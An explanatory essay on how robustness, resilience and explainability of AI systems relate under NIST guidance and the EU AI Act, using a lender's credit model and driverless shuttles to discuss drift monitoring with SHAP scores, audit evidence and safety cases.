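NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards agency's risk framework, counts an AI system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, or keep functioning through them and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, singles out problems that arise from contact with people or other systems, and calls for both technical and organisational measures.

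Both documents use the word "robustness" more broadly than researchers who calculate a robustness radius. NIST defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". Under the AI Act, a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The robustness guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on such plans. A lender could therefore have a valid certificate that no small change to an input alters a decision, but lack the backup that a regulator expects of a "robust" system. An auditor should ask what a provider means by the word in its report.

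### A fragile model in a resilient system

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a camera and a model that classifies the road ahead as clear or blocked. Mud covers the lens, and the model classifies the road as clear. The model isn't robust to this fault. But a separate program detects that the camera and a radar disagree, stops the shuttle and alerts a remote operator, who takes over. The system is resilient even though its model made a dangerous mistake.

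A second shuttle might have a model that copes perfectly with mud, but only one computer to run it on. If that computer overheats, nothing is left to steer or stop the shuttle. Its model is more robust than the first shuttle's, but the system is less resilient.

An auditor with a complete and faithful explanation of the first model could learn that brown pictures lead to the answer "clear", a failure that the rest of the system has to catch. But she couldn't learn from it whether the radar works, how often the program compares the two sensors, or whether anyone answers when the shuttle calls.

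A broken data feed can cause a lender's model to approve people it would normally refuse. Suppose a credit bureau reports how many times each applicant has defaulted, and an error sets this number to zero for everyone. The SHAP charts for applicants who have defaulted will then show a clean record counting in their favour. The charts correctly describe how the model used the number, even though the number is wrong.

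The harm from such a failure depends on whether the lender detects it and responds properly. If an automatic check catches 95% of these failures, and staff take over properly in 90% of the cases it catches, the lender handles 85.5% of them and fails to handle about one in seven. Neither percentage depends on the model's weights, so the auditor can't work out either one from any explanation of the model.

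The same is true of other parts of the system:

| Part of the system | How it can fail | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The backup has the same fault, or nobody is on duty | A drill in which someone switches off the main model |
| Monitoring | The alarm comes too late or goes to an unread mailbox | Deliberate faults, with the response times |
| Updates | A new version removes a check | The change log, and a test of restoring the old version |
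| Tools | A model that could only read records gains permission to change them | The live account's permissions |
| Containment | Someone leaves a test environment connected to the internet | Attempts to reach outside systems from within it |

The last two matter most for AI agents, which act through other software. A mistake in a network setting can let an agent reach systems its developers meant to block, without changing any explanation of the model.

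However, explanations can help with the first row. If past defaults have a long bar in the charts for both the main model and the backup, the auditor has reason to suspect that one broken feed would disable both. She can confirm this by cutting the feed in a drill. If past defaults are missing from the backup's chart, she should still run the drill, because feature scores can miss inputs that matter.

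### Changes in explanations as a sign of drift

A resilient lender also has to notice when its model stops working well. The direct way is to compare predictions with repayments, but it may take a year or more to find out whether someone has repaid. In the meantime, the lender can watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the model's explanations.

*Explanation Shift* (2022) proposes comparing the SHAP scores for new cases with those for earlier ones. Suppose new applicants have lower incomes but higher savings, so that income lowers the model's average score by 0.10 more than before and savings raise it by 0.10 more. A monitor that tracks only the average score won't raise an alarm, because the average is unchanged, but the SHAP scores for both inputs have moved. Now suppose many applicants have switched to another phone company, which the lender records but the model ignores. A monitor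 that tracks all the inputs will raise an alarm, although the change affects no decisions and correctly computed SHAP scores stay the same.

Experiments on tabular data support the idea. *Explanation Shift* reports that its measures can outperform measures of change in the inputs or predictions. The 2025 thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* finds that changes in explanations reveal changes in the inputs better than the best alternatives it tested. Both leave open whether the approach works for images or text, and *Explanation Shift* acknowledges that no method is best for every kind of shift.

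A later study, however, found that SHAP explanations could stay stable while models' performance collapsed. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained two kinds of tree-based model on datasets that included German credit records and COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants. They then altered the test data without retraining the models, for example by adding random noise or multiplying each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5. In some cases the false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly flags) rose sharply for protected groups while the explanations did not change.

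Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Zafar and colleagues averaged the size of each feature's SHAP scores, listed the top features before and after the change, and measured how similar the two lists were. Suppose these are the lender's lists:

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | Income |
| 2 | Past defaults | Past defaults |
| 3 | Loan amount | Savings |
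| 4 | Savings | Loan amount |
| 5 | Age | Time in job |

Four features are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Two features have the same rank on both lists, so the rank agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the scores. If noise doubled every feature's average score, the lists would be identical and both measures would equal 1, however many mistakes the model made. A method that compares the full distributions of scores could detect the doubling. So the study is good evidence against using a list of top features as an alarm, but weaker evidence against monitoring SHAP scores in general. The researchers also created most of the drift artificially and made some of it deliberately severe, so it may not resemble the drift a lender encounters.

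SHAP scores, however they are compared, also cannot show whether the link between applicants' details and repayment has changed, because they depend only on the model, the applicant and the background cases. Suppose a recession makes people less likely to repay than others with the same incomes, savings and records were a year ago. If the applicants' details look the same as before, the explanations will too, however far accuracy has fallen. The 2025 thesis acknowledges this limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same limit in monitoring inputs, and adds that some changes in inputs do no harm.

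The lender could instead estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model gives 1,000 approved applicants an average 90% chance of repaying, and its probabilities have been reliable in the past, about 900 should repay. But if only 800 will repay because of the recession, the estimate will still be 900.

| What the lender monitors | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
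| Inputs | New kinds of applicant | Changed repayment by the same kinds of applicant |
| SHAP scores | New kinds of applicant, if the model treats them differently | Changed repayment by the same kinds of applicant |
| The model's confidence | More borderline cases | Cases in which the model is confident but wrong |
| Repayments | A loss of accuracy on approved loans, after a delay | Refused applicants who would have repaid |

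Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors, partly because each one failed to detect some changes. In the COMPAS data, for example, a monitor that checked one input at a time did not detect a subtle change in age, although the false positive rate had risen. Their framework calls for an audit if any of four checks fails: the overlap of top features, their rank agreement, a test for drift in the inputs, or the confidence-based estimate.

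This catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. If each check gave a false alarm in 5% of months, independently of the others, the lender would get at least one false alarm in 18.5% of months, or about two months a year. That is tolerable if someone investigates each alarm, but staff who get too many may start to ignore them.

In the example of the broken feed, the SHAP scores for past defaults would suddenly become almost the same for everyone, which is an obvious warning. But the lender could get the same warning more easily from a rule that raises an alarm when a hundred applicants in a row have no defaults. Explanations are more useful for changes that nobody thought to write a rule for. Whichever method the lender uses, the auditor should change some data in a test copy of the system and time how long someone takes to respond.

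### What the AI Act asks of explanations

The AI Act requires some explanations, but mainly to help people use or challenge a system's outputs. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must give instructions to the organisation that uses it. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the supplier has tested and validated the system. Separately, and only "where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its outputs, and include information that helps users interpret those outputs.

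A lender that buys a credit model should therefore receive test results as well as any explanations. A bar chart may help a loan officer interpret a score, but it can't replace the test results. The instructions must also cover maintenance, the changes the supplier planned at the time of the original assessment and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. An auditor checking resilience will probably find this information more useful than the chart.

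The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. Someone refused a loan could ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help her challenge a mistake about her income. But the lender can explain the refusal properly without establishing whether its model is robust or has a backup.

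Most of the duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, a law firm's note from 3 December 2026, gives the same dates.

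These duties generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without being subject to them, as long as it didn't significantly change the model's design.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation, in Article 86, has been postponed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 15. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender might therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

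A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development. The European Commission must also issue guidance by September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after their release. Until then, an auditor has little official help in deciding how much drift a lender may tolerate.

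The auditor also has little guidance on explanations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify any techniques for making a system explainable to an auditor. The paper also distinguishes explainability from auditability, which is whether outsiders can systematically check a system against set criteria. Auditability depends on documents, logs and access, and a system can be auditable without being explainable. Under the Act, independent organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk systems. According to the paper, these bodies' work includes checking technical documentation and risk management, and carrying out tests.

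### What assessors make of explanations

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warns against relying on post-hoc explanations in assessments, calling their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". It accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. Two of the reasons for its doubt, according to *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, a summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony, are that different methods can disagree and that people can manipulate the results.

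The BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on committees working out how to implement the AI Act. The BSI's warning applies much less to an explanation that the auditor can check with a single query, such as a counterfactual.

Legal scholars have reached a similar view by asking what each area of law needs from an explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines company law, data protection, product safety and liability, mostly in Europe. A refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision, whereas someone responsible for a product's safety may need an explanation of the whole model. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any of these areas. The biggest gaps are in correctness and in stating how certain an explanation is. Comparing several methods can expose errors, but they know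 of no established way to decide between explanations that disagree.

A certification scheme from Switzerland shows where explanations might fit in practice. Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, developed it with a certification company after analysing 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, including the EU aviation regulator's guidelines on machine learning. The scheme sets objectives for an applicant, each with one or more ways to show compliance:

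| Area | Objectives | Ways to show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Under one objective, the applicant identifies and documents methods that meet the system's explainability needs. For a linear regression, this can include naming the inputs with the largest coefficients, which is close to what the lender's bar chart does. Under another objective, the applicant provides performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the results the applicant expects on training and test data. The chart could help the lender with the first objective but wouldn't supply any of the figures for the second.

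The number of objectives in an area is a poor guide to its importance. Forster and colleagues had only two for safety and planned to add data privacy later, so an auditor shouldn't read a pass as covering all four properties. They also note that developers built most available testing software with little connection to regulation, so it isn't entirely clear whether that software is suitable for checking compliance.

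### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case can combine these different kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An auditor can then ask what each piece of evidence contributes and what would follow if it were wrong.

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that explanation methods, alongside other evidence, can help justify confidence in a critical system. They want developers to explain their own decisions too, such as why they chose a dataset and how they balanced different kinds of error. If a feature matters to a model because of the data its developers selected, explaining the model alone can't justify the choice of data. They also warn that people will place unjustified trust in explanations that look more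 rigorous than they are.

Suppose the lender claims that if the credit bureau's feed fails, the model will decide at most 20 applications using wrong data before staff take over. The model handles at most two applications a minute, so the lender has to stop it within ten minutes. Its argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A failed feed could change decisions | Past defaults have a long bar in the SHAP chart, and changing them alone changes some decisions | Explanation, confirmed by a test |
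| The monitor raises an alarm in time for a shutdown within ten minutes | It did so in all 59 simulated failures | Test |
| Any alarm stops automatic decisions at once | The switch has three yes-or-no signals, and the lender tried all eight combinations | Proof by trying every case |
| Staff can take over the waiting applications | Staff rotas and the log of a real outage | Records |
| The lender tested the system that is now in use | Matching software versions and settings | Records |

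The auditor should question the second row first. If the monitor passes all 59 random drills, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of failures like the simulated ones. The lender's claim of success every time is therefore too strong and should be changed to "in at least 95% of feed failures". Even the weaker claim depends on whether the drills resemble real failures. The third row is a proof only if the switch responds to nothing except the three signals.

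The explanation played a modest role, helping the lender see that this feed needed protection. The auditor could remove the chart without affecting the rest of the case, because the test in the same row also shows that past defaults affect decisions. The drills, however, are the lender's only good evidence that its monitor works.

A wrong explanation could do more damage by understating an input's importance. If the chart gave a short bar to an important input, the lender might decide not to protect the feed that supplies it. The drills on past defaults would still succeed, and nobody would discover the gap. The lender has only eight inputs, so it can avoid this by simulating the failure of every feed. The operator of a system with thousands of inputs may need explanations to decide which failures to simulate first, but some of the drills should then use inputs chosen at random.

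Formal explanations could give the auditor stronger evidence, because they come with a proof about the model. For some applicants, a verifier might prove that the remaining inputs determine the decision whatever the number of past defaults, so a broken feed couldn't change the outcome. If the verifier proved this for 70% of a large random sample, the auditor could expect the failure to put only about six of the 20 decisions at risk.

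The lender also has to keep the case up to date. If it makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it has to repeat the 59 drills, because they tested the old setting.
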